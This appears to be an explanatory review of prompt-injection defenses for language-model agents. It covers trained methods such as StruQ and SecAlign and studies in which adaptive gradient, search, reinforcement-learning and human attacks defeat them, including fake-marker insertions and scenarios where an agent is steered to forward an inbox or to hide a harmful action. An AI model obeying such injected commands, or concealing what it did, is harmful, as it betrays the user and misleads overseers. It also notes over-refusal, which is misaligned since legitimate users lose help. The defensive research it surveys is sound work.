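# Adaptive attacks against prompt-injection defenses and what they reveal about learned goals

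## Prompt injection and the training meant to stop it

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a language model to follow instructions in text from someone with no authority to give them. It became a practical problem when companies connected chatbots to email, web browsers and files, because a model that reads a stranger's web page for a user also reads any commands the stranger has left there. Developers respond partly by training the model on examples of injected commands until it ignores them. Several defenses of this kind scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks, which use attacks written in advance, but failed against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or revises in response to the particular defense. These failures don't establish what the model learned. Training may have taught it only to recognize familiar attacks, or to serve the wrong party, or the model may just have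 the weakness to worst-case inputs found in most trained systems.

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email, and the user asks it to summarize the latest message from a supplier. The message contains a proposal to move a delivery from Thursday to Friday, followed in the same plain text by a command to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the injection fails, the assistant summarizes the proposed change and perhaps warns the user about the odd request. If it works, the assistant uses its send function to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger.

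The user here is a principal, a party whose instructions the model should follow. So is the developer who built the mail assistant and gave it standing instructions. Whoever wrote the supplier's email is not a principal, even if the supplier is an honest business making an innocent request, such as for a purchase order number. The assistant can report the request to the user, who decides what to do about it. Developers want the model to follow instructions only from principals, regardless of any instructions in other text, which we will call the source rule.

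### One stream of text, divided into roles

Ordinary software keeps its commands separate from the data it works on. A mail program, for example, keeps its code apart from the text of the emails it handles. A language model receives commands and data together. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) that contains the developer's setup text, the user's request, the supplier's email and the model's own earlier output.

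Developers divide the stream of text with role labels, which record where each part came from. OpenAI (2025) distinguished five roles and assigned each a level of authority in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

| Role | Where the text comes from | In the email case | Authority of instructions in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Rules for the product as a whole | Above developer and user |
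| Developer | The company that built the application | Standing instructions for a mail assistant | Below system, above user |
| User | The person using the application | The request for a summary | Below developer |
| Assistant | The model | The call to the mail tool, later the summary | None |
| Tool | A program that the model has called | The email, including the command to forward the inbox | None |

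The application sets these labels, and the supplier cannot change them. But the supplier controls every word inside the email and can make it read like a user's message or an official notice. The labels are also just tokens in the model's input, and nothing built into a standard language model prevents text under a tool label from steering the output. A label's effect therefore depends on what the model has learned in training to do with it.

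The role label can't distinguish a request from an injected command when both are in the same message. This can happen in OpenAI's format, which lets developers use the user role as a catch-all for data, so a developer may paste the supplier's email straight into the user's message. The format has a separate content type for untrusted text, and OpenAI also tells the model to treat quoted text as untrusted. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, add another role for those steps. As Ye and colleagues point out, this role is meant to hold text that the model trusts and acts on, which makes it attractive for attackers to imitate.

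### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The email case is an indirect prompt injection because the attack arrives in third-party content that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on automated red-teaming (authorized attempts to make a model fail in order to study or fix the failure), contrasts this with direct injection, in which the user types the attack and tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. For example, a user might talk the mail assistant into revealing its confidential setup text. For indirect injection, the OpenAI team gives its automated attacker goals that include extracting simulated private data, getting untrusted code to run and deleting directories.

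In a jailbreak, the attacker, usually the user, tries to get content that the developer has trained the model to withhold from everyone, such as advice on making a virus spread more easily, by rewording the request or wrapping it in fiction. The problem is what the request asks for, whereas an indirect injection may ask for something that would be acceptable if it came from someone else. Users do sometimes want to forward their whole inbox, and a good assistant would help them do it. The assistant should treat the same sentence as an instruction when the user types it, but only as data when it appears in the supplier's email.

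Researchers define prompt injection differently. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a role with higher privilege, such as when a user message is written to look like a system prompt. Others treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as separate. Indirect injection is the cleaner test of what a model has learned about authority, because an experimenter can keep the wording of a command fixed and change only its source.

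### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI ranks the sources of a model's instructions in what it calls the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users can conflict, and that each has an authority level the model should use to resolve the conflict.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a procedure for deciding which instructions the model should follow. The model first treats everything in the Spec, and all unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages, as candidate instructions. It then discards any candidate that conflicts with the letter or intent of a higher-level instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and text marked as untrusted are not candidates unless an instruction with authority delegates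 some of that authority to them.

This is stricter than putting tool outputs at the bottom of a ranking. In the email case, the user asked for a summary and never mentioned forwarding. If the email had low authority, its forwarding command wouldn't conflict with the user's request, so a rule for settling conflicts wouldn't apply and the command could go through as an extra task that nobody had forbidden. If the email has no authority, the command is only a fact about the email's contents.

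A user can give a supplier's email authority by telling the assistant to do whatever it asks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update clarified that models may also, in some cases, treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Coding agents depend on this, since programmers leave files of standing instructions for them in a project's folders. Wallace and colleagues class one such file, the user's AGENTS.md, as privileged and assume that an attacker cannot edit it. A model that follows the source rule therefore can't ignore every command in a tool result, and has to judge whether a principal has explicitly or implicitly authorized the command.

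OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The list of risks did change. In 2025, OpenAI had classed obedience to malicious instructions on a website under "misaligned goals", along with deleting a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. The 2026 list puts third-party manipulation in its own class, separate from failures that originate with the model. OpenAI thus reclassified the same failure within a year, though a heading in a policy document is not evidence about what goes on in a network's weights.

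The new edition also has a section on context, covering memory, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, gives OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The agent treats the new details as information and lets a principal decide whether to act on them. Preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. KIberblick also repeats OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

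Anthropic asks for much the same behavior in its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Other people in a conversation, other AI agents, and inputs such as documents, search results and tool outputs are non-principals, and Claude should treat their instructions as information, not as orders in their own right. Anthropic gives the example of a user sharing an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow those instructions directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when working out what its principals would want.

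Under that last clause, an assistant should do more than ignore the injected command. An assistant that follows Anthropic's guidance well might tell the user that the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, which most users would want to know. The training methods below mostly have the simpler goal of making the model reply as though the injected command had never been there.

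### Defenses outside the model

Besides training the model to resist prompt injection, developers can use defenses that leave its weights unchanged. A prompt can warn the model that the email is only data. A filter, usually a smaller classifier, can scan the email before the main model reads it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters prompt guards and distinguishes them from defenses by fine-tuning. Restrictions in the surrounding software work whatever the model outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends narrow permissions, a check of every tool call against the user's authorization, and mandatory human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations. An assistant without permission to send mail cannot forward the inbox even if it follows an injected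 instruction to do so, but this restriction reveals nothing about what the model has learned.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI named the trained approach and described an early method for it. They argued that models of the time tended to give a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. To teach models to rank these sources, they built two kinds of training examples.

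In the aligned examples, the lower-ranking instruction serves the higher-ranking one. The team split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them in messages of different rank. They then trained the model to respond as it would have to the undivided request. In the misaligned examples, the lower-ranking instruction conflicts with the higher-ranking one, and the team trained the model to respond as it would have if it had never received the lower-ranking instruction.

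Without the aligned half, a model could do well by disregarding users in general. This would be over-refusal, which means refusing or ignoring legitimate requests because they resemble attacks. The team made the simplifying assumption that any instruction in a web page or tool result is misaligned, so the supplier's email would have produced a training example whose target is a plain summary of the delivery news.

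OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a widely used chat model at the time, on this data in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the target responses. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own responses, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

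The paper reported that resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the team had deliberately excluded jailbreaks from the training data, and the researchers took this as evidence that the model had learned the hierarchy and could apply it to new attacks. But a model that had only become more likely to refuse unusual prompts would also resist more jailbreaks, and the trained model did refuse more of the harmless prompts that the team had designed to look like attacks.

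### StruQ: reserved markers and supervised fine-tuning

Web developers have known about a similar problem, SQL injection, for decades. A visitor types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them because the program has inserted the visitor's text into its own query. The usual fix is to send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately. Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to apply this separation to language models in *StruQ* (2024), short for "structured queries".

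StruQ has two parts. The first is ordinary software that prepares the model's input. It places the trusted instruction after one reserved marker and the untrusted data after another, and deletes anything in the data that looks like a reserved marker, so that no real marker from the supplier's email reaches the model. The second is training that teaches the model to treat the text after each marker differently, because the markers have no effect without it.

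For the training data the team used Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, some of which come with a passage of data to work on. They left part of the collection as it was. Into other examples they inserted a second instruction, borrowed from elsewhere in the collection, at the end of the data. Some of these insertions were bare. Others came after a fake marker and a fake answer, as though the first task were already finished. In every case the target stayed the answer to the original instruction. Recast for the email case, one attacked example looks like this:

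| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction, after its reserved marker | Summarize this email. |
| Data, after its reserved marker | The supplier's note about the delivery, followed by a command to forward the inbox to an outside address |
| Target response | The supplier would like to move Thursday's delivery to Friday. |

The borrowed commands in the real training set are everyday requests typical of Alpaca, and none involve inboxes or stolen data. This was a sensible choice for teaching the source rule, because the model cannot succeed by spotting harmful content.

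Training uses the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. Write $x$ for the full prompt, $y$ for the target response, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss shrinks as the model gives each token of the correct summary a higher probability. StruQ starts with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The model therefore learns from the same examples both to follow instructions and to follow only those in the instruction part.

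The target in the table is an answer, never a refusal or an alarm, so the model should ignore the injected command and write the summary. Li and colleagues formalize defense training as fitting a label, "benign" or "attack", to each prompt. This is a useful simplification, but StruQ's examples have no such label.

More than one rule also fits the training examples. In each attacked example, the extra command is in the data part, as the source rule requires, but it is also at the very end of the prompt and usually unrelated to the text before it. A model would produce the right summary whether it had learned "obey only what follows the instruction marker" or "skip the last command in the prompt". The second is a surface rule, meaning one keyed to wording, position, format or topic that gives the right answer on the training data without tracking the source. Where both rules yield the same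 response, the loss is the same. Li and colleagues later found that models defended with StruQ and SecAlign had learned cues of this kind.

In its own tests, StruQ looked strong against handwritten attacks. The injected command asked for a particular word, and an attack counted as successful if the reply began with that word. The attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which this happened, stayed below 2%. StruQ also reports a harder case, in which a program used the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens. This attack still succeeded on more than half of the test prompts against the defended Llama model.

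### SecAlign: preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the right response without explicitly penalizing the wrong one. As the correct summary becomes more likely, the other responses become less likely in total, but the response the attacker wants may not. The model may become very likely to summarize the email and still have a modest probability of forwarding the inbox, which a determined attacker can then try to raise. Chen and David Wagner, two of the researchers behind StruQ, developed *SecAlign* (2024) with colleagues at Meta to address this gap.

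SecAlign shows the model two responses to the same injected prompt and trains it to prefer one over the other. Built on the email case, a preference pair looks like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt, $x$ | The instruction to summarize, and the supplier's email with the forwarding command in it |
| Preferred response, $y_w$ | The supplier would like to move Thursday's delivery to Friday. |
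| Dispreferred response, $y_l$ | Done. I have forwarded your inbox to the address in the message. |

The team again inserted one Alpaca instruction into the data of another example, so Alpaca already contained an answer to each instruction. They labeled the answer to the original instruction as preferred and the answer to the inserted one as dispreferred, so no human rater had to compare the two.

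The loss comes from direct preference optimization, a method that other researchers had developed for training models on human preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The terms are these:

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response $y$, which is either the preferred one, $y_w$, or the dispreferred one, $y_l$.
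- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. $\Delta(y)$ measures how far training has moved a response up or down from where it started.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how much a given movement counts. A small $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the reference before the loss levels off.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

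At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the summary by 5 and lowered that of the forwarding reply by 15. The margin $m$ is then $0.1 \times (5 + 15) = 2$, and the loss has dropped to about 0.13. Most of that drop came from making the forwarding reply less likely, which StruQ's loss does only indirectly.

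This loss depends only on the difference between the two movements, so it can fall even while the good summary becomes less likely, as long as the forwarding reply falls further. Each pair also loses influence as the model learns it, because its gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. This weight is one half at the start and about 0.12 at a margin of 2. Once some feature of the training examples, whatever it is, is enough to separate the two responses by a wide margin, the remaining examples do little to teach the model a different feature.

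The original SecAlign report gave success rates below 10% of test prompts for a range of attacks. These included gradient-based searches, which are far more sophisticated than the simple insertions in the training data. StruQ had done much worse against these searches. The models also largely kept their general usefulness. These results suggested that models trained with SecAlign had done more than memorize familiar attacks, but attackers later broke the defense by tailoring their methods to it.

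### Meta SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign both came out of experiments on fairly small models. Their training replies were plain text, whereas the harm in the email case comes from a function call that sends the mail. *Meta SecAlign* (2025), from an overlapping group at Meta and Berkeley, applied the method to models that people might deploy, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The group released the resulting weights.

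They made three changes to the training recipe. They added a new role to the model's conversation format to hold untrusted data, so that the system and user roles could keep their usual meaning. They put the injected command sometimes before and sometimes after the genuine data, so that the model could not rely on skipping the last command. And they had the undefended model write the preferred and dispreferred responses itself instead of using Alpaca's ready-made answers, which came from an older and weaker model. Training a strong model to imitate those answers can make it worse at its ordinary work.

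The group tested the models on seven security benchmarks and nine benchmarks of general usefulness. The training set still consisted of generic instructions with no tool use, but the resistance carried over to tasks in which the model called tools or navigated websites. The group reported the best combination of security and usefulness among open models at the time. This transfer is some evidence for the source rule, because a habit tied to the look of Alpaca passages should have helped little with web pages and tool results. The evidence is limited because the attacks in those benchmarks were fixed in advance, and a command inside a web page can share many surface features with a command inside an Alpaca passage.

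The big developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to resist prompt injection. In the common practice, as Wallace and colleagues describe it, developers expose the model to malicious inputs from human red-teamers, other models or real attacks on products, and reward it for resisting them. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this doesn't require an ideal written response for every case, only a way to check whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI has since added self-play, in which an attacking model trains alongside the defenders. Wallace and colleagues explain that the older collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model can quickly overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

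## Fixed benchmarks and adaptive attacks

Most published success rates for prompt-injection defenses come from fixed benchmarks. AgentDojo, one of the most widely used, simulates an assistant that handles email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. Each scenario pairs a user's task, such as summarizing unread email, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside address. The benchmark puts a prewritten injection where outside text normally appears, such as the body of an email, and a program checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task. An adaptive attacker can start from the same scenario but rewrites the injection after seeing how the model responds.

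### What each test measures

Let $p(a, s)$ be the probability that the model does what the attacker wants when it reads injection $a$ in scenario $s$. A fixed benchmark with $m$ injections and $n$ scenarios estimates the average

$$F = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(a_i, s_j).$$

Many of these injections were included because they worked on earlier models. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, describes the result as robustness to a frozen distribution of attacks, which real attackers have no reason to stay within.

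An adaptive attack has a budget $B$, which may count queries to the model, added tokens, computing time or hours of human work. If it counts queries, the attack estimates

$$R(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Pr\left[\text{at least one of } B \text{ attempts on } s_j \text{ succeeds}\right],$$

where each attempt may depend on the model's replies to all the earlier ones. This is the worst failure that one particular attacker can find within the budget. It is only a lower bound on the model's weakness, since a better attacker might break more scenarios with the same number of queries.

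A model can have $F$ close to 0 and $R(B)$ close to 1, because one working injection per scenario is enough to raise $R(B)$, and that injection may not be on any existing list. For the mail assistant, $F$ is a fair guide to the risk from spammers who copy old injections, and $R(B)$ is a fair guide to the risk from someone who can practice on the same assistant before emailing the user. Papers use "attack success rate" for $F$, for $R(B)$, and for the share of individual attempts that succeed, so two reported rates may not be comparable.

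### Repetition and adaptation

Even a small failure rate gives a patient attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 0.01$ and $k = 150$, this is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 78%. The attacker has about a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts. A defense that stops 99% of injections may therefore do little against someone who can send the assistant 150 emails.

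The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often false. A model that always picks its most probable next token gives the same reply to the same email, so resending the email achieves nothing. The chance of success can also vary between scenarios. A model with an average failure rate of 1% might fail 1% of the time in every scenario, in which case 150 independent attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 78% of them. Or it might always fail in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, in which case 150 attempts per scenario would succeed in only 1% of them.

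Adaptation changes the probabilities themselves. Write $p_i$ for the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success is then

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

When an attacker repeats the same attack, $p_i$ tends to fall, because repeated failures are evidence that the scenario is hard. An attacker who learns from the replies can make $p_i$ rise. For example, an attacker might have a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts and, after finding a promising approach, a 10% chance on each of the next 30. The chance that at least one of the 80 attempts succeeds is then about 97%, compared with 55% if the chance per attempt stays at 1%.

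### Four families of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts adaptive attacks into four families that need different kinds of access to the target system.

| Family | What revises the injection | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | An algorithm that uses the model's own gradients | The model's weights, known as white-box access |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model whose weights change as it earns rewards | Queries and a score for each reply, sometimes computed from the model's output probabilities |
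| Search | A language model that rewrites the more promising earlier attempts | Queries and the replies |
| Human | People who read the replies and try again | Queries and the replies |

OpenAI's GPT-Red uses reinforcement learning. Attacks on language models have often worked better without access to the model's weights, although that access was the greatest advantage against image classifiers.

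### Twelve published defenses

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The team chose the family of attack that seemed most likely to work against each one, and the chosen attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

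Three of the twelve were trained defenses. A reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case the team tested. A similar attacker had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks. Meta SecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but a search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

The team also ran the search on models without any extra defense, which lets readers see what Meta SecAlign's training changed. The results cover 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. The fixed attack here is a single template from the benchmark.

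| Model | Fixed attack, share of scenarios | Search attack, share of scenarios | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta SecAlign's training of Llama 3.3 70B cut the fixed attack's success rate to a seventh, but left the search almost as successful as before. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the training gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That conclusion is fair for an attacker who can make 800 queries, but the training did raise the median number of queries needed for a successful attack from 14 to 37, which would matter to an attacker who gets only a few tries. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Meta SecAlign did, but it still failed in most scenarios, despite having blocked every fixed-template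 attack. The team expects that a larger budget would break it more fully, but did not test this.

The defenses outside the model did no better on the whole. Two methods that use prompts to mark out or repeat the trusted instruction let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, but the search beat each of them in more than 95% of scenarios. The search also got past three of the four filters placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 90% of the time. It got past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time, but that filter also reduced the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

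MELON, another of the twelve defenses, was easier to break when the attacker knew how it worked. It runs the model twice, the second time without the user's real request, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call both times. A search designed without knowledge of this mechanism still succeeded in 76% of scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. When the team gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Against a detector called Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker failed almost completely at first, and a test that only repeated those early attempts would have made the detector look sound. Midway through training, the attacker found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

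Automated attackers can also raise their scores in ways that reveal little about the defense. In the StruQ experiments, one learned to do this by repeating the target phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The team checked successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

The human part of the study was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked the agent through a web page that showed its actions after each attempt, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. This comparison favors the humans, because the search had one run per scenario while many people tried each one independently. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse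 than the search.

The competition also showed that the success rate per attempt may be a poor measure of a defense when the attackers are people. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard. The rate was probably higher with the filter because different people entered the two challenges or some had learned from earlier ones, since the filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers.

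Nasr and colleagues left out systems that decide which tools the agent will use before it reads any outside text. An injection can't add a tool call in these systems, so the attack would have failed by design in most scenarios. The study is therefore evidence only about defenses that rely on a model or a filter to recognize or resist an injection.

### Attacks that use the weights

Two earlier studies gave the attacker white-box access. One of them, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight defenses on 100 scenarios, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The adapted attacks succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against every defense. One defense, adversarial fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of attacks it had resisted. It had cut the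 success rate of fixed attacks on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. A separate detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

Some of that rise comes from the stronger attack and would have appeared without any defense. Fixed attacks succeeded in only 9% of scenarios on the undefended Llama agent, so an adapted attack that succeeds in over 50% on a defended version also exceeds the rate for fixed attacks with no defense. Measuring how much a defense helps also requires the adaptive result for the undefended model, as in the Meta SecAlign comparison.

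In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and the original SecAlign. SecAlign had almost completely resisted GCG, the standard gradient-based attack, which searches for tokens that make the attacker's desired output more probable. Pandya's team instead targeted the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. Their attack searches for tokens that shift this weight toward the injected command.

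Pandya and colleagues used the defenders' own test. They drew 50 of its 208 prompts at random but had enough hardware to run only 40. They also varied the number of tokens the attacker could add, which was 20 in the SecAlign evaluation. The table gives the share of the 40 prompts on which each attack succeeded against SecAlign.

| Added tokens | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, attention-based | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, attention-based |
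|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Five more tokens nearly tripled the new attack's success rate on the Llama model. With 15 more, even GCG succeeded on 45% of the prompts for Llama and 70% for Mistral. An attacker who writes a whole email has room for far more than 35 tokens, so the original limit was not very realistic. StruQ was easier to break. At the original limit, GCG and the attention-based attack together succeeded on 38 of the 40 prompts for Mistral and 31 for Llama.

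Pandya and colleagues propose reporting success at several budgets, because a strong defense should weaken only slightly as the budget grows. In a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries but only 66% at the full budget.

### How the gap varies with the attacker

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared the most successful of several fixed attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones for each of seven defenses, including Meta SecAlign. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the fixed attacks succeeded in 21.7% of scenarios on average across the defenses, and the adaptive attacks succeeded in 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

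The defenses that did best against fixed attacks weakened the most under adaptive ones. The attack success rate rose from 5.7% to 50% for PIGuard on Qwen3-4B, and from 4.5% to 25% for Meta SecAlign. When the defense was to repeat the user's prompt after the untrusted text, the best fixed attack already succeeded 25.5% of the time, and adaptive attacks added only two percentage points.

The fixed rate covers 420 scenarios, while the adaptive rate covers 40 that the team picked because a fixed attack had already worked in them on the undefended model. This choice probably widened the gap between the two rates. But the adaptive attacks were fairly weak. The best of them broke the undefended Qwen model in only 57.5% of the 40 scenarios, and an attacker who began by trying the fixed attacks should have done better.

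Results for the same defense differ a lot between studies. Meta SecAlign failed in 96% of scenarios for Nasr and colleagues and in at most 25% for He and colleagues, who used smaller models and a search with 200 queries instead of 800. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time in the earlier study and 50% in the later one. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its injections using a few queries, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of the adapted ones. The studies agree that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but their numbers can't be used to rank the defenses, because success rates also depend on the model, the attacker and the query budget.

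### A public competition

Another test with human attackers used models as their developers had trained them, mostly without added defenses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with UK and US government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

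The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The organizers left four early scenarios out of the reported success rates. A participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. In one example, the agent marks an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. An attack that worked but left a visible trace usually counted as a failure, so the success rates understate how often the models took harmful actions.

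The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found a successful attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37.

These figures also show the limits of the repetition formula. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus. If they had spread these evenly across the scenarios, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios instead of 13. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or have attracted much less effort.

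Successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. For a few models, successes rose more steeply after someone found an approach that others could reuse or that worked in many scenarios. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. A fixed benchmark of attacks collected from weak models will therefore tend to overstate how robust a strong model is.

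Participants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they couldn't continue the attack after the agent replied. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack. Kimi K2, the only model the team tested both ways, resisted the rerun attacks slightly better with reasoning on. The contest's rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in daily use. Gray Swan has continued the competition with further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

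### Where automated attacks are weak

Hiring people to attack a new defense is expensive, so most researchers test it with an automated attacker. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested two such attackers, GCG and a search method, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Against Qwen3-4B, the best version of the search method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and the best version of GCG in 24.1%, although GCG could use the model's weights.

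GCG's gradients contributed very little. When Hofer's team replaced the tokens GCG suggested with random ones, still keeping whichever worked best, the attack's success rate on a subset of scenarios rose from about 25% to about 33%. Pandya and colleagues had also found, in a different setting, that gradient-guided and random versions of GCG did equally well on average over 50 prompts. So SecAlign earned its near-perfect record against GCG by resisting a method hardly better than guesswork.

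Attacks that work on one model often fail on another. GCG injections tuned on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effectiveness on larger Qwen models, succeeding in 22% to 36% of attempts, but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests a defense with attacks tuned on a small open model may therefore see a low success rate that has little to do with the defense.

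When the search method attacked GPT-5 directly, an injection meant to work across many tasks succeeded in 4.7% of attempts and broke 30% of the scenarios in at least one of four runs. Injections tailored to each scenario succeeded in 4.5% of attempts but broke only about 14% of the scenarios. The tailored attacks worked on fewer scenarios but more reliably, which cannot be seen from the average success rate per attempt.

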